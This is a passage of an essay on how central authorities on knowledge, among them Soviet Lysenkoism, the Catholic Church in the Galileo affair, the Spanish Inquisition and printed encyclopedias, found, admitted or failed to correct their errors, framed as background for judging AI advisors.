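# Historical central authorities on knowledge: how they failed, how they held up, and what they suggest about AI advisors

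## Central authorities on fact and how to judge them

In August 1948 the Soviet Union's academy of agricultural sciences, with Stalin's approval, condemned genetics as a false science. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky recount in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (2019) that geneticists could not return to their research until after 1964. The United States Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, corrects its employment figures every month. In *The Employment Situation* (2026), its release of 6 November, the bureau raised its estimate of jobs added in September from 29,000 to 60,000 and printed the old figure, the new figure and the reason together.

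Each of these bodies was a *central epistemic authority* ("epistemic" means "related to knowledge"), an institution that most people in a society rely on for answers in some field and that has few rivals in practice. Churches with their own courts, standard encyclopedias, news agencies and national broadcasters have also filled this role. The newest candidate is the *AI advisor*, an AI system, such as a chatbot or an AI search engine, that people consult for facts, explanations or judgments. Since every such authority makes mistakes, much depends on its capacity for *self-correction*, which means finding, admitting and repairing its own errors without having to be overthrown or replaced.

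### Reliance, exit and punishment

How many people rely on an authority, whether they may look elsewhere, and whether anyone punishes them for disagreeing are separate questions. Heavy reliance does not imply coercion. Most people who talk about American employment use the bureau's numbers, but an economist who distrusts them may publish her own. Expertise does not guarantee reliance either. Worsnip notes in *Deference to Experts* that many people, especially in the United States, reject the expert consensus on climate change, vaccines and economics.

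*Exit* is the ability of users or experts to turn to another source or another country. *Protected dissent* means rules or customs that let insiders contradict the authority without losing their post or their freedom. A society can have some of one but little of the other. Soviet biologists could work in genetics again after 1964, but Borinskaya and colleagues describe a tacit ban, lasting until the mid-1980s, on criticising Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who led the 1948 campaign against genetics. People who tried to investigate the affair faced prosecution or had to leave the country.

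### Why people defer at all

The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, took as its motto *Nullius in verba*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* translates roughly as "take no one's word for it". Nobody could follow that rule in everything they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car keeps stalling because of the carburetor, and that his irregular heartbeat is a specific, named condition. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He might never be able to understand some of the evidence for what he believes. For example, he believes in relativity, though he could not master freshman calculus.

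Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Person B has good reason to believe a claim if B has good reason to believe that person A has good reason to believe it, usually because A has carried out the inquiry and B has not. B's reasons for trusting A add nothing to the case for the claim itself, so the chain of trust must end with somebody who holds the actual evidence. Hardwig thinks B's belief can be rational even if B could not conduct the inquiry or assess its merits, and might not understand its results. Otherwise, he argues, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, which he finds absurd.

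Scientists also have to rely on other people's knowledge, much as everyone else does. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then analysed the data, and one of them, which handled about a third of it, spent about 60 person-years on the analysis. The work yielded 47 events of the kind the physicists were looking for. According to Hardwig, many of the authors would not even know how a given number in the paper was produced.

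The reasons for deferring to one *central* authority are more mundane than the reasons for deferring to experts in general. Checking one source takes less effort than comparing ten, and a common reference lets people settle disputes. An employer and a union that disagree about inflation can both accept the official index and continue bargaining, even if each suspects the index is slightly off.

The drawback of a central authority is *correlated error*, in which many people make the same mistake at once because they rely on the same source. Suppose a thousand people look up facts in a thousand independent almanacs, each of which is wrong on one entry in twenty. On any given question, about fifty people will be wrong, and their neighbours can correct them. If everyone instead uses the same, equally accurate almanac, the average number of mistakes is still fifty per question. But now nobody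 is wrong on nineteen questions out of twenty, and everybody is wrong on the other one, so no neighbour can notice the mistake.

According to Hardwig, a layperson who accepts that someone is an expert cannot rationally overrule her, and can catch only the more obvious quacks by asking questions. But he allows laypeople to refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, will not acknowledge a mistake that would damage her standing, or is covering for her peers or giving in to pressure from them. These grounds matter more to laypeople than to colleagues, who can test the argument itself. Someone who cannot judge genetics may still be able to judge the conditions under which geneticists work, or the conditions inside an institution.

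### The four steps of a correction

Correcting an error takes work that somebody has to do, as *Efficient Scientific Self-Correction in Times of Crisis* points out about science. Someone has to detect the error and report it, the authority has to admit it, and the correction has to reach the people who believed the error. Any of these steps can fail while the others work, and this can easily happen even in present-day research, where nobody goes to prison for a correction.

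Errors in published research can go undetected when nobody repeats the studies, and repeating them is expensive. One project set out to repeat 50 important cancer studies but cut the list to 18, largely because of cost but also because the original papers left out details of their methods. Of the first 13 replications to finish, five gave results similar to the original, according to *Four erroneous beliefs thwarting more trustworthy research*. A similar project in psychology tried to reproduce 100 findings and succeeded with 36 percent of them by the conventional statistical standard. A failed replication does not prove that the original was wrong, but before these attempts readers had little way to tell which findings were shaky.

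Often somebody knows about an error and keeps quiet. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 316 researchers, of whom 44 percent had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. They had made this public in only 17 percent of the cases they described. Among those who had not gone public, 68 percent did not feel sure enough, 46 percent thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, a third worried about hurting their coauthors' feelings, and about a quarter feared how others would see it. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the team recruited through social media and mailing lists, and respondents may be more self-critical than most researchers or have more lost confidence to report. The reasons for silence are more informative because they are so ordinary.

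The authority can also receive a report of an error and fail to act on it. Rohrer and colleagues cite evidence that many medical journals print correction letters late or not at all, and they mention researchers who met reluctance when trying to retract or correct their own papers. Fear for one's reputation is an obvious motive for holding back, though according to *Improving open and rigorous science* it is unclear whether correcting an error harms a researcher. Sometimes the process is quick. After the psychologists Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine published a study of testosterone and women's preferences in makeup, a colleague who wanted to use their open data in a workshop told them of doubts about the statistical model. They looked into it over a couple of days, found that the key effect was no longer significant, and immediately asked the journal to retract the article.

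Even an honest correction can fail to reach readers. In January 2018 a major German weekly newspaper uncritically cited a research finding that a later paper had already corrected. After someone alerted the journalist, she published her own correction less than a month after the original article. Anyone could have read the scientific correction, but it was not attached to the original paper. Rohrer and colleagues want journals and databases to link corrections permanently to the papers they correct.

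### Correction lag and lock-in

*Correction lag* is the time between when good evidence of an error becomes available and when the authority publicly corrects it. Scientists have often taken comfort in the thought that the truth comes out eventually. *The Shifting 'Self' of Science's Self-Governing Capacity* quotes a 1983 passage in *Nature* according to which the scientific process will probably expose fraud in the long run, though this "certainly does not apply to the short run". Correction lag measures how long that short run lasts.

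This number is uncertain because people can disagree about when the lag starts and ends. For Soviet genetics, the lag is about sixteen years if we count from the ban in 1948 to the subject's return after 1964. But geneticists already knew around 1930 that Lysenko was wrong to think that chilling seeds produced heritable changes, and counting from then roughly doubles the lag. If repair includes the freedom to say in public what went wrong, the lag is more than fifty years.

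*Lock-in* occurs when a false belief persists because someone has closed or weakened the ways of challenging it. A slow committee only delays a correction, but abolishing the committee and the university courses that trained its members produces lock-in. Lock-in tends to reinforce itself because, without the courses, fewer people each year can detect the error, so fewer report it and the authority faces less pressure to admit it.

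### Six questions to put to an authority

People who cannot check an authority's answers themselves can still ask whether there is an *outside check*, meaning a result that the authority does not control and that shows whether it was right. Examples include a harvest, a bomb test, or prices collected by someone else. The American jobs figures rest on a sample covering about 26 percent of payroll employees, and once a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics compares them with nearly complete counts from unemployment-insurance records. The bureau's *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark* put the estimate for March 2025 at 861,000 jobs too high, or about half a percent. This check is not fully external, since the bureau handles both sets of numbers and the gap reflects errors in each. But employers file the insurance records for their own reasons. A check also needs people who are free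 to act on it. Soviet harvests could have served as a check on Lysenko, but when his methods failed, he blamed enemies.

One test of a central authority is whether people can leave it for another source. Koppl (2021), in *Public health and expert failure*, argues that monopoly power makes bad expert advice more likely and that competition among experts is generally the best safeguard. Hardwig, however, argues that a layperson who cannot rank disagreeing experts must either suspend belief or pick a side on grounds that are not rational. The option to leave therefore probably does the most good when it is available to people who can tell a better source from a worse one, such as rival experts, foreign colleagues and professional users.

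One way to judge a central authority is by whether it protects dissent. Insiders are often the first to know of an error, and if worry about a coauthor's feelings keeps some of them quiet, the threat of dismissal or arrest will silence many more.

It helps to ask who appoints and pays an authority's leaders, because of the danger of *capture*, in which a government, owner or faction that gains from particular answers takes over the authority's judgments. Independence guards against capture, but Koppl, in *Expert Failure*, complains of government experts whose position protects them from competition and from the consequences of their decisions. A rule that stops a minister from firing a statistician over an unwelcome figure may also keep a bad statistician in her job. It therefore also helps to ask who can remove the leaders, and on what grounds.

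If an authority claims to be infallible, admitting any error means giving up that claim as well as the particular point. Such an authority will probably take longer to admit errors, and will prefer reinterpreting an old statement to withdrawing it.

Finally, an authority can be judged by whether its *revisions* are visible, meaning that it publishes changes to earlier statements and leaves the old version and the reason in view. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, having raised its estimate for September 2026 from 29,000 jobs to 60,000, cut it to 3,000 in the December release. The bureau also states that a monthly change must reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, so all three figures are compatible with no change at all, even though the revisions look like incompetence to a casual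 reader. An office that showed only its latest number would look steadier but give its users less to judge it by.

### What a few cases can support

Treated as yes-or-no questions, the six conditions have 64 possible combinations of answers. There are not 64 well-documented central authorities in history, let alone several for each combination, so nobody can estimate the separate effect of each condition as one might in a large statistical study.

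In the cases that do exist, hindsight makes the early evidence look clearer than it was. Most people who challenge an established science are probably wrong, so an authority that dismissed them all might have a good record for long stretches. It would look foolish only in the exceptions, which are the cases historians write about.

Lasting errors also get more attention than ones fixed quickly. Borinskaya and colleagues mention a list of several hundred works on Lysenko and the session of 1948, while an error that an office fixed within weeks gets a footnote at most. More reading can't fill every gap, because a correction lag has an end date only if someone eventually exposed the error. The most complete cases of lock-in are therefore missing from the record.

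Causes also occur together. Borinskaya and colleagues connect the 1948 session with Stalin's wish to subordinate science to ideology, the Cold War, the hope of ending food shortages by miraculous methods, and quarrels between rival schools of biologists. The same state controlled the scientists' institutes and imprisoned some of its critics. Any one of these might have been enough, or several might have been needed, and a single case cannot show which. Comparison is more reliable where one condition changed while the rest of the institution stayed much the same, or where letters and minutes show the step at which correction of a known error stalled.

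## Churches with legal power over belief, 1543 to 1992

In 1500 the Catholic Church was an authority on far more than worship for most people in western Europe. Its courts ruled on marriages and wills, its clergy taught in most schools and universities, and its theologians had a say in any question that touched on the Bible, including some about the sky. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus, a Polish astronomer and cathedral canon, published *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres*, in which he argued that the Earth spins daily and circles the sun once a year. He dedicated the book to the pope. The Church banned its central idea in 1616, allowed it again about two centuries later, and took longer still to say that the ban had been a mistake.

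### The Inquisition, the licence and the Index

The Protestant Reformation broke the Catholic Church's monopoly in northern Europe and made the Church stricter where it still had power. In 1542 Pope Paul III set up the Roman Inquisition, also called the Holy Office, a court of cardinals that tried people suspected of heresy. The older Spanish Inquisition was separate and answered to the Spanish crown.

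Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* describes two ways Church officials controlled books, examination before printing and prohibition afterwards. An author first needed an *imprimatur* (Latin for "let it be printed"), which in Rome came from an official called the Master of the Sacred Palace. Licences were worth money to printers such as Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, who published more than forty editions of a single approved prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*.

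The Index of Forbidden Books dealt with works already in print. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, trace the first formal list to the University of Paris in 1544. By 1556 the Paris list contained more than 500 condemnations, and universities, cities and local inquisitions elsewhere had drawn up their own. Rome issued indexes from 1559 and soon assigned the work to a separate committee of cardinals, the Congregation of the Index. Catholics needed permission to read a listed book until 1966, when the Church abolished the Index as law.

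All this depended on cooperation from governments. Venice had one of Europe's great printing industries, and its printers faced very little censorship until 1547. That year, according to Comino, Galasso and Graziano's *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, a change in the European balance of power altered the republic's relations with the papacy.

### The ban on a moving Earth

On 5 March 1616 the Congregation of the Index declared that the doctrine of the Earth's motion was false and contrary to Scripture. It banned a book by the friar Paolo Foscarini, who had tried to reconcile the doctrine with the Bible, and suspended Copernicus's *On the Revolutions* pending corrections, which it published in 1620. Palumbo's *…that the Earth moves and the Sun stands still* describes a copy in a Roman library that a reader altered exactly as instructed. Astronomers could still use Copernicus's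 mathematics to predict where a planet would appear, but they could not say that the Earth really moved.

A few days before the decree, Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, one of the Church's leading theologians, had privately told Galileo Galilei, the best-known Copernican in Italy, to give up the doctrine. In 1632 Galileo published his *Dialogue on the Two Chief World Systems*, in which three characters argue over the evidence and the Copernican side comes off better. Church censors had licensed the book, but the Inquisition tried him anyway. Much of the trial concerned what he had agreed to in 1616. The Inquisition's file contained an order not to discuss the Earth's motion in any way, while Galileo had a certificate from Bellarmine that barred him only from holding or defending the doctrine.

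On 22 June 1633 the court found Galileo "vehemently suspected of heresy", and he renounced the doctrine under oath. He spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Pope Urban VIII wanted the news to spread, and *Retrying Galileo, 1633–1992* (Finocchiaro, 2005) describes how papal ambassadors and local inquisitors received orders to publicize it, and how it reached professors of mathematics and philosophy. Finocchiaro calls this publicity effort unique.

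### What Galileo could not prove

The Church's defenders have a fair point that Galileo's evidence did not prove that the Earth moves. Through his telescope he saw that Venus goes through phases like the moon's, which ruled out the ancient system in which every planet circles the Earth. But the phases fitted equally well with the system of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles a stationary Earth.

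Copernicus's theory also seemed to fail a test. If the Earth travels around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year, an effect called parallax. Nobody at the time could see this shift. The Copernicans replied, correctly, that the stars must be enormously far away, but this sounded like an excuse. Astronomers first measured stellar parallax reliably in the 1830s.

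Galileo's favourite argument for the Earth's motion was wrong. He thought the tides came from the Earth's daily spin combined with its yearly motion around the sun. The spin adds to the yearly motion on one side of the planet and subtracts from it on the other, so he reasoned that each sea speeds up and slows down once a day, making its water slosh like water in a moving barge. This would produce one main high tide a day, but most coasts have two. Galileo dismissed the correct idea that the moon helps cause the tides.

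In a 1615 letter to Foscarini, Bellarmine wrote that if someone truly demonstrated that the Earth moves, theologians would have to be careful about the biblical passages that seem to say otherwise, and admit that they had not understood them. The Vatican's 1992 report praised him for this. Coyne (2017), in *The Church’s Most Recent Attempt to Dispel the Galileo Myth*, objects that the report quoted selectively. Coyne was a Jesuit astronomer and a member of the papal commission behind the report. He points out that in the same letter Bellarmine treated the Earth's rest as a matter of faith, because the Holy Spirit had said it, and compared denying it to denying that Abraham had two sons. Bellarmine also thought that our senses plainly show the Earth standing still, so it is hard to see what demonstration he would have accepted.

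Even if he was sincere and Galileo's case was weak, that would not have justified a ban. A weak argument is a reason to withhold belief, and the believers in a stationary Earth had no proof either. Finocchiaro credits the Church historian Pio Paschini with seeing in the 1940s that, if neither side could prove its case, the better arguments should count, and the telescope had been strengthening the Copernican ones. According to Coyne, Church officials discussed no science in 1616 or 1633 and ignored the telescopic observations.

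A ban also makes it harder to find the evidence that would overturn it. Bellarmine said he would believe in a demonstration when somebody showed him one, then delivered an order that, on Coyne's reading, stopped Galileo from looking for one. New theories rarely come with proof, so a censor who demands it in advance will suppress the right ones along with the wrong ones. Coyne, in *A tragic mutual incomprehension*, adds that Galileo should have been free to continue even if Copernicus had turned out to be wrong.

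### Permission, 1744 to 1835

Direct evidence that the Earth moves came in 1729, when the English astronomer James Bradley reported that every star appears to trace a small loop each year. This happens because the Earth is moving as the starlight arrives, much as falling rain seems to slant towards someone who is running. By then most astronomers had already accepted Isaac Newton's physics. It is reasonable to measure the correction lag from Bradley's discovery, though a harsher judge could measure it from 1616, since the ban was bad policy even without proof that the Earth moves.

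The Catholic Church relaxed its restrictions in very small steps. In 1744 a Padua edition of Galileo's works included the *Dialogue*, with the Inquisition's approval. According to Coyne, the editors had to print the sentence of 1633 and Galileo's abjuration alongside it, add a preface stressing that the Earth's motion was hypothetical, and leave out the two letters in which Galileo explained how to read the Bible on scientific questions.

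In 1757 a consultant named Lazzari advised the Congregation of the Index to drop its general ban on "all books teaching the earth's motion and the sun's immobility". Finocchiaro translates his report in full. Lazzari argued that the ban had been prudent in 1616, because most astronomers then rejected the idea, even its supporters conceded that it contradicted the literal words of Scripture, and nobody could prove it. By 1757, he said, none of this was still true. He cited what "the principal academies" believed and quoted the *Encyclopédie*, which Rome banned two years later, on how freely the French taught Copernicus. He also argued that the idea was compatible with the literal words of Scripture. A man sitting in the stern of a moving ship can properly say that he is sitting still, and the Bible can say in the same sense that the sun moves and the Earth does not.

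Lazzari had also talked to the best astronomers in Rome. One of them, the Jesuit Roger Boscovich, had published attempts to reconcile modern discoveries with a stationary Earth. But he told Lazzari several times that he found a stationary Earth most improbable by natural reason, and that one could believe in it only by deferring to faith. So the experts inside the institution had detected the error and were telling its officials about it, but getting the institution to act was difficult.

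The Index of 1758 silently dropped the general ban but kept the individual bans on five books, including those of Copernicus and Galileo. This left it unclear what a Catholic could say, which led to a dispute in January 1820. Giuseppe Settele, a priest who taught astronomy at the University of Rome, wanted to publish a textbook that treated the Earth's motion as a fact. Filippo Anfossi, the Master of the Sacred Palace, refused to license it. Casanovas (1989) writes in *Giuseppe Settele and the final annulment of the decree of 1616* that Settele could have avoided all difficulty by writing "supposing the earth moves", but he insisted on stating it as a fact.

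Settele appealed to Pope Pius VII, and the Inquisition took his side. Its consultants and chief legal adviser wrote opinions for him, while newspapers in Germany, France and Holland reported on the dispute. On 16 August the cardinals and the pope ruled that he could publish. Anfossi still would not sign, and printed a booklet explaining why, so the pope had another official sign. The book came out on 2 January 1821. The next year Anfossi refused to license an extract from it, and the Inquisition ruled that he must not reject any work for teaching that the Earth moves. The five books remained on the Index until the 1835 edition, which left them out without comment.

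The lag in permitting the view was thus 93 years from Bradley to the general ruling of 1822, or 106 years to the removal of the books. Rome did so little to announce its changes that some Catholics did not know about them. Finocchiaro mentions a Spanish bishop who wrote to the Inquisition in 1829 to ask whether Catholics could hold the Copernican system. He got copies of the recent rulings but no definite answer.

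### Admission, 1979 to 1992

None of these steps required anyone to say that the Church had been wrong, and its officials took care not to. According to the translation in Inters' *Decree of Approval for the Work "Elements of Astronomy" by Giuseppe Settele*, the ruling for Settele came with a request that the book include notes explaining that later observations had removed the old difficulties. Maurizio Olivieri, the Inquisition official who did most to help Settele, went further. He argued that the Church had been right to condemn Copernicus's system on scientific grounds, because it used circular orbits and epicycles (small circles riding on larger ones), and real orbits are not like that. Coyne says that Olivieri wanted to "safeguard the good name of the Holy See", and that he seems to have doubted his own argument.

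The Church defined papal infallibility only in 1870, and the decree of 1616 and the sentence of 1633 came from committees of cardinals. Rome could therefore have withdrawn both without contradicting its own doctrine, so a claim to be infallible does not fully explain its conduct. Its officials were defending its reputation, a motive that institutions with no doctrine of infallibility also have.

The reluctance lasted well into the twentieth century. In the 1940s Paschini wrote a life of Galileo for the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's scientific body, and Church authorities kept it out of print. The academy published it in 1964, after Paschini's death, with changes that weakened his criticism. The Second Vatican Council, which met from 1962 to 1965, regretted that some Christians had not respected the independence of science. The statement referred to Galileo only by citing this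 biography in a footnote. Inters' *A Commentary to the Contemporary Attitude of Church’s Magisterium* calls this reference "discreet".

*Galileo and the Catholic Church* dates the Church's first frank acknowledgment of responsibility to 1979, when Pope John Paul II said that Galileo had suffered "at the hands of men and organisms of the Church". He then set up a commission, which finished in 1992. Inters' *On the Galileo Affair* (1992) gives his closing speech of 31 October, in which he said that most theologians of the time had failed to distinguish Scripture from its interpretation, and that Galileo had been more perceptive about this than his opponents. He also described a "tragic mutual incomprehension" and faulted Galileo for refusing to present an unproven system as a hypothesis. Newspapers reported an apology or a pardon, according to Astronomy's *Oct. 31, 1992* (2025).

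Coyne was disappointed with the 1992 speech. The pope blamed "theologians" without naming any, and did not mention the Inquisition, the Congregation of the Index, the order of 1616, the abjuration or the two popes responsible. In this respect he was less candid than in his 1979 speech. Finocchiaro is kinder to the pope. He thinks the pope quietly declined to endorse the most anti-Galilean parts of his commission's report, and that clear papal praise for Galileo's way of reading the Bible was worth having. The report relied on the work of the German historian Walter Brandmüller, who defended the Inquisition's "right to make mistakes". Finocchiaro replies that such a right raises the question of whether there is also a duty to admit those mistakes.

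The Church admitted the error in 1979, 250 years after Bradley. It had given permission much sooner, probably because astronomers and teachers needed permission to do their work, while hardly anyone's work depended on an apology.

### The calendar, the cathedrals and the devil's advocate

The same institution had successfully corrected the calendar. Julius Caesar's calendar assumed a year of 365.25 days, which is about eleven minutes too long. By the sixteenth century the spring equinox, which the Church used to fix the date of Easter, had drifted ten days from its official date. The Church was slow to act here too, since the English friar Roger Bacon had complained to the pope about the drift in the 1260s. But Pope Gregory XIII's commission adopted a plan by a physician, Luigi Lilio, and sent a summary to Catholic rulers and universities for comment. In 1582 the pope decreed that 15 October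 would follow 4 October, and that century years would be leap years only when divisible by 400. The average year is now 365.2425 days, which is off by about a day in three thousand years.

In this case, anyone could check the calendar by observing the equinox. Nobody had to give up a doctrine either, since the old calendar had come from a pagan Roman.

The Church supported astronomy generously because it needed to date Easter. The historian John Heilbron argued in *The Sun in the Church* (1999) that it gave astronomy more money and social support, from the late Middle Ages to the Enlightenment, than any other institution and probably more than all others together. Several large churches doubled as solar observatories, with a hole in the roof and a line on the floor to track the sun's image. In the 1650s, Giovanni Cassini used such a line in a church in Bologna, then papal territory, to measure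 how the size of the image changed over the year. His results supported the account of the orbit by Johannes Kepler, a Copernican whose textbook was on the Index, but they could not show whether the sun or the Earth was moving.

From the late sixteenth century the Church also paid an official, called the promoter of the faith or "devil's advocate", to argue against every candidate for sainthood by looking for flaws in their character and natural explanations for their miracles. Prospero Lambertini did this for about twenty years. Later, as Pope Benedict XIV, he approved the decision to drop the general ban on Copernican books. John Paul II greatly reduced the role in 1983, and went on to canonise several times as many people as all the earlier popes of the century combined. The same reform lowered the number of miracles required, and John Paul II wanted more saints, so the increase does not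 by itself show that the devil's advocate had been holding back weak cases. The office covered only candidates for sainthood, and nobody had the job of arguing for Copernicus in 1616.

### A state church with weaker means

The Church of England also had legal privileges, but after 1689 it could do much less to people who disagreed with it. The Toleration Act of 1689 let Protestants outside the church, known as Dissenters, worship openly if they swore loyalty and accepted most of the church's articles of belief. Catholics and people who denied the Trinity did not benefit. In 1695 Parliament let the law requiring licences for books lapse.

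The church kept control over careers. Oxford required students to subscribe to the church's articles on entry, and Cambridge required it before they took a degree. Reforms in the 1850s opened most ordinary degrees to students who would not subscribe, and an act of 1871 abolished nearly all the remaining religious tests outside divinity. William Whiston, who succeeded Newton as professor of mathematics at Cambridge, lost his post in 1710 for denying the Trinity. He moved to London, where he published his views and lectured on science in coffee houses. Dissenters who could not get into the universities set up academies, and one in Warrington employed the chemist Joseph Priestley.

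Clergy could also appeal to a body outside the church. In 1862 an ecclesiastical court convicted two clergymen for writing too critically about the Bible, and two years later a committee of the Privy Council, a state body, overturned the convictions. Such tests of belief waste talent and encourage people to hide what they think, but they do not produce lock-in, because the people they exclude can still publish.

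### What exit changed

Galileo benefited from other countries' presses too. A Latin translation of the *Dialogue* appeared in Strasbourg in 1635, two years after the trial, and a Dutch firm published his last great book in 1638. Palumbo notes that the *Dialogue* circulated for the rest of the century only "beyond the Alps". Access to foreign presses did not reassure everyone. René Descartes was living in the Protestant Netherlands when he heard of the verdict, and he still withdrew a finished book that described the Earth as moving.

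Protestant leaders were not especially friendly to Copernicus, and some quoted the Bible against him, but no Protestant church could enforce a ban across many countries. Astronomers could therefore keep working somewhere, and Lazzari later presented the consensus they built abroad to the Congregation of the Index. People's ability to leave the Catholic Church's authority thus helped to correct it, but also let them reject the Church when it was right. Britain, for example, was wary of a papal reform and kept the old calendar until 1752.

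To measure how the indexes affected printing, Becker and colleagues combined all the Catholic indexes of the sixteenth century with a catalogue of known European books printed up to 1650. They compared listed authors with unlisted ones before and after each listing, allowing for lasting differences between authors and between cities. After the Paris index of 1544, the output of books by forbidden authors fell by more than two-thirds relative to other authors. Some of this drop may be an artefact, because censors destroyed copies and printers used false names, but it is too large to dismiss. The team also found that cities where forbidden material made up a larger share of printing attracted more famous people and grew faster. This is weaker evidence that censorship did harm, because a busy trading city might have had lax censors, many visitors and rapid growth all at once.

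### Spain after the trials

In *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution* (2021), Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth looked for effects that outlasted the Spanish Inquisition (1478 to 1834). They gathered records of 67,521 of its trials, out of an estimated 136,000. For each present-day municipality, they took the years with surviving records and calculated the share in which the Inquisition tried at least one local person. They compared this share with modern surveys, census data on schooling, and incomes estimated from satellite images of lights at night.

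Places with more persecution are worse off today. Median income per person was 19,450 euros where the records show no trials, and below 18,000 where the Inquisition had been active in more than three years out of four. The share of people with higher education, which averaged 47.5 percent, was 2.7 points lower where the Inquisition had been active in half of all years than where it had never been active. Trust in other people was also slightly lower. The team calculates that Spain's national production would be 4.1 percent higher if there had been no Inquisition.

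One objection is that the inquisitors may have gone to places that were already poor. Drelichman and colleagues have no income data from the fifteenth century, so they used hospitals as a sign of a town's wealth. Hospitals cost money to run, and towns had founded most of them in the early sixteenth century. Persecution was about five times as intense in towns that had one, perhaps because the Inquisition funded itself through fines and confiscations and so had reason to prefer richer targets. Controlling for hospitals reduced the link between persecution and income by a third.

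The 4.1 percent figure deserves little confidence because it depends on treating a correlation as an effect, and the researchers say they cannot strictly establish causation. About half of all municipalities have no recorded trials, and for many of them nobody can tell whether the Inquisition stayed away or the records are lost. The trust data cover fewer than 15 percent of municipalities, and the schooling result is not statistically significant in one version of the analysis that counts trials instead of years. A hospital is also a crude measure of how rich, educated or trusting a town was.

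If the link is causal, fear of one's neighbours is a more likely explanation than lists of banned books. The trials began with secret denunciations and relied on testimony from relatives and acquaintances. More than a quarter were for "heretical propositions", which included things people had merely said aloud.

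## Official and standard encyclopedias, 1751 to 2026

The *Encyclopédie* that Lazzari quoted to the Congregation of the Index in 1757 began as a plan to translate an English reference work. The Paris printer André Le Breton and three partners hired the writer Denis Diderot and the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert to edit it, and the two expanded it far beyond the original plan. Between 1751 and 1772 the publishers issued 17 volumes of text and 11 of engraved plates. At least 139 people wrote for it. The articles covered theology and crafts such as stocking-making, and some treated the Church and the crown less respectfully than French censors expected.

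### A banned book that became the standard one

A French publisher needed a royal privilege, which licensed a book and gave its holder the sole right to sell it. The king's council banned the first two volumes of the Encyclopédie in 1752 but soon let publication resume. After a man stabbed Louis XV in 1757, officials grew more afraid of irreligious writing. The council revoked the privilege in March 1759, and Rome banned the work the same year.

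Guillaume-Chrétien de Malesherbes, who directed the book trade, had to enforce the council's decision, but he wanted the project to survive. Diderot's daughter later wrote that Malesherbes once warned her father that he was about to order his papers seized, and offered to hide them in his own house. After the ban the publishers obtained a new privilege for the plates alone, so they could offer subscribers the plates instead of a refund. Diderot went on editing the text in private, and its last ten volumes came out together around the start of 1766 with a false place of publication. The project depended on one sympathetic official whom the king could have replaced at any time, so its dissent was not protected.

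Le Breton did damage that the censors had not. After Diderot had approved the final proofs, Le Breton and his foreman secretly cut passages that they thought dangerous, and they destroyed the manuscripts. Diderot found out in 1764 when he looked up one of his own articles in print. He wrote Le Breton a furious letter, but finished the work and did not warn the subscribers, who had no way to know that anything was missing. In 1947 the scholars Douglas Gordon and Norman Torrey published many of the lost passages from a surviving set of proofs.

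Cheaper reprints followed, and the historian Robert Darnton estimated that publishers had printed about 24,000 sets across all editions by 1789. By then the government tolerated the trade.

### How errors live in print

The editors of a printed encyclopedia ask an expert to write each article. This keeps out many mistakes, but often nobody on the staff knows enough to catch the ones the expert makes. If a reader reports an error, the editors can't correct it until the next printing. The copies already sold still contain it, and children may be copying from them thirty years later.

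The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which first appeared in Edinburgh between 1768 and 1771, became the standard work in English. Its owners usually brought out a new edition every decade or two until the 1930s, when they switched to "continuous revision", reprinting the whole set every year with changes to a fraction of the articles. This let them fix some errors sooner, but buyers saw a recent date at the front of the set and could not tell which articles were decades old.

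Harvey Einbinder, an American physicist, worked this out by comparing printings. In *The Myth of the Britannica* (1964), he listed more than 600 substantial articles in the 1963 printing that came from editions at least half a century old. One example was the article on Galileo, which presented the story that he dropped weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa as fact, even though the scholar Lane Cooper had published a book in 1935 on how little evidence there was for it.

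Einbinder's list overstates the number of errors, because an old article can still be accurate. An essay on a medieval poet may last for a century. But the list does show that the publisher had no reliable way of finding articles that were no longer accurate. Customers put little pressure on it either, since a family that had just paid several hundred dollars for one encyclopedia was unlikely to buy a rival to check it. The company published a thoroughly reorganised edition in 1974, though it is hard to say how much Einbinder had to do with that.

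### The Bering Sea

The *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* had no rivals at home. Its first edition began appearing in 1926, with the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin on the editorial board. The state shot him in 1938, before the edition was complete. In 1949 the government ordered the editors of the second edition, by decree, to demonstrate the superiority of socialist culture.

Volume 5 of that edition, published in 1950, contained an admiring article and a full-page portrait of Lavrentiy Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police. After Stalin died, Beria's colleagues arrested him and had him shot in December 1953. Early in 1954 the publisher sent subscribers replacement pages and recommended that they cut out the Beria pages with scissors or a razor blade and put the new ones in. The new pages had extra material on the Bering Sea and an expanded entry on Friedrich Wilhelm von Bergholz, an eighteenth-century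 courtier from Holstein.

The publisher had good reason to change the article, which left out Beria's part in mass arrests, deportations and killings. But the editors removed the entry instead of adding what he had done and acknowledging that the 1950 article had concealed it. A reader with the new pages would not learn that Beria had existed, let alone that the encyclopedia had praised him. Readers who noticed the removal had reason to doubt the other pages too.

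But the publisher could not take back the volumes it had sold, so the erasure worked only if subscribers cooperated. Some did not, and libraries abroad kept both sets of pages. Printed volumes are hard to change, which made the *Britannica* slow to correct but also made the Soviet encyclopedia hard to falsify. Editors of an online encyclopedia can fix an error for every reader in a second, but they can delete a page just as quickly unless something forces them to keep the old version.

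### *Nature*'s comparison and later ones

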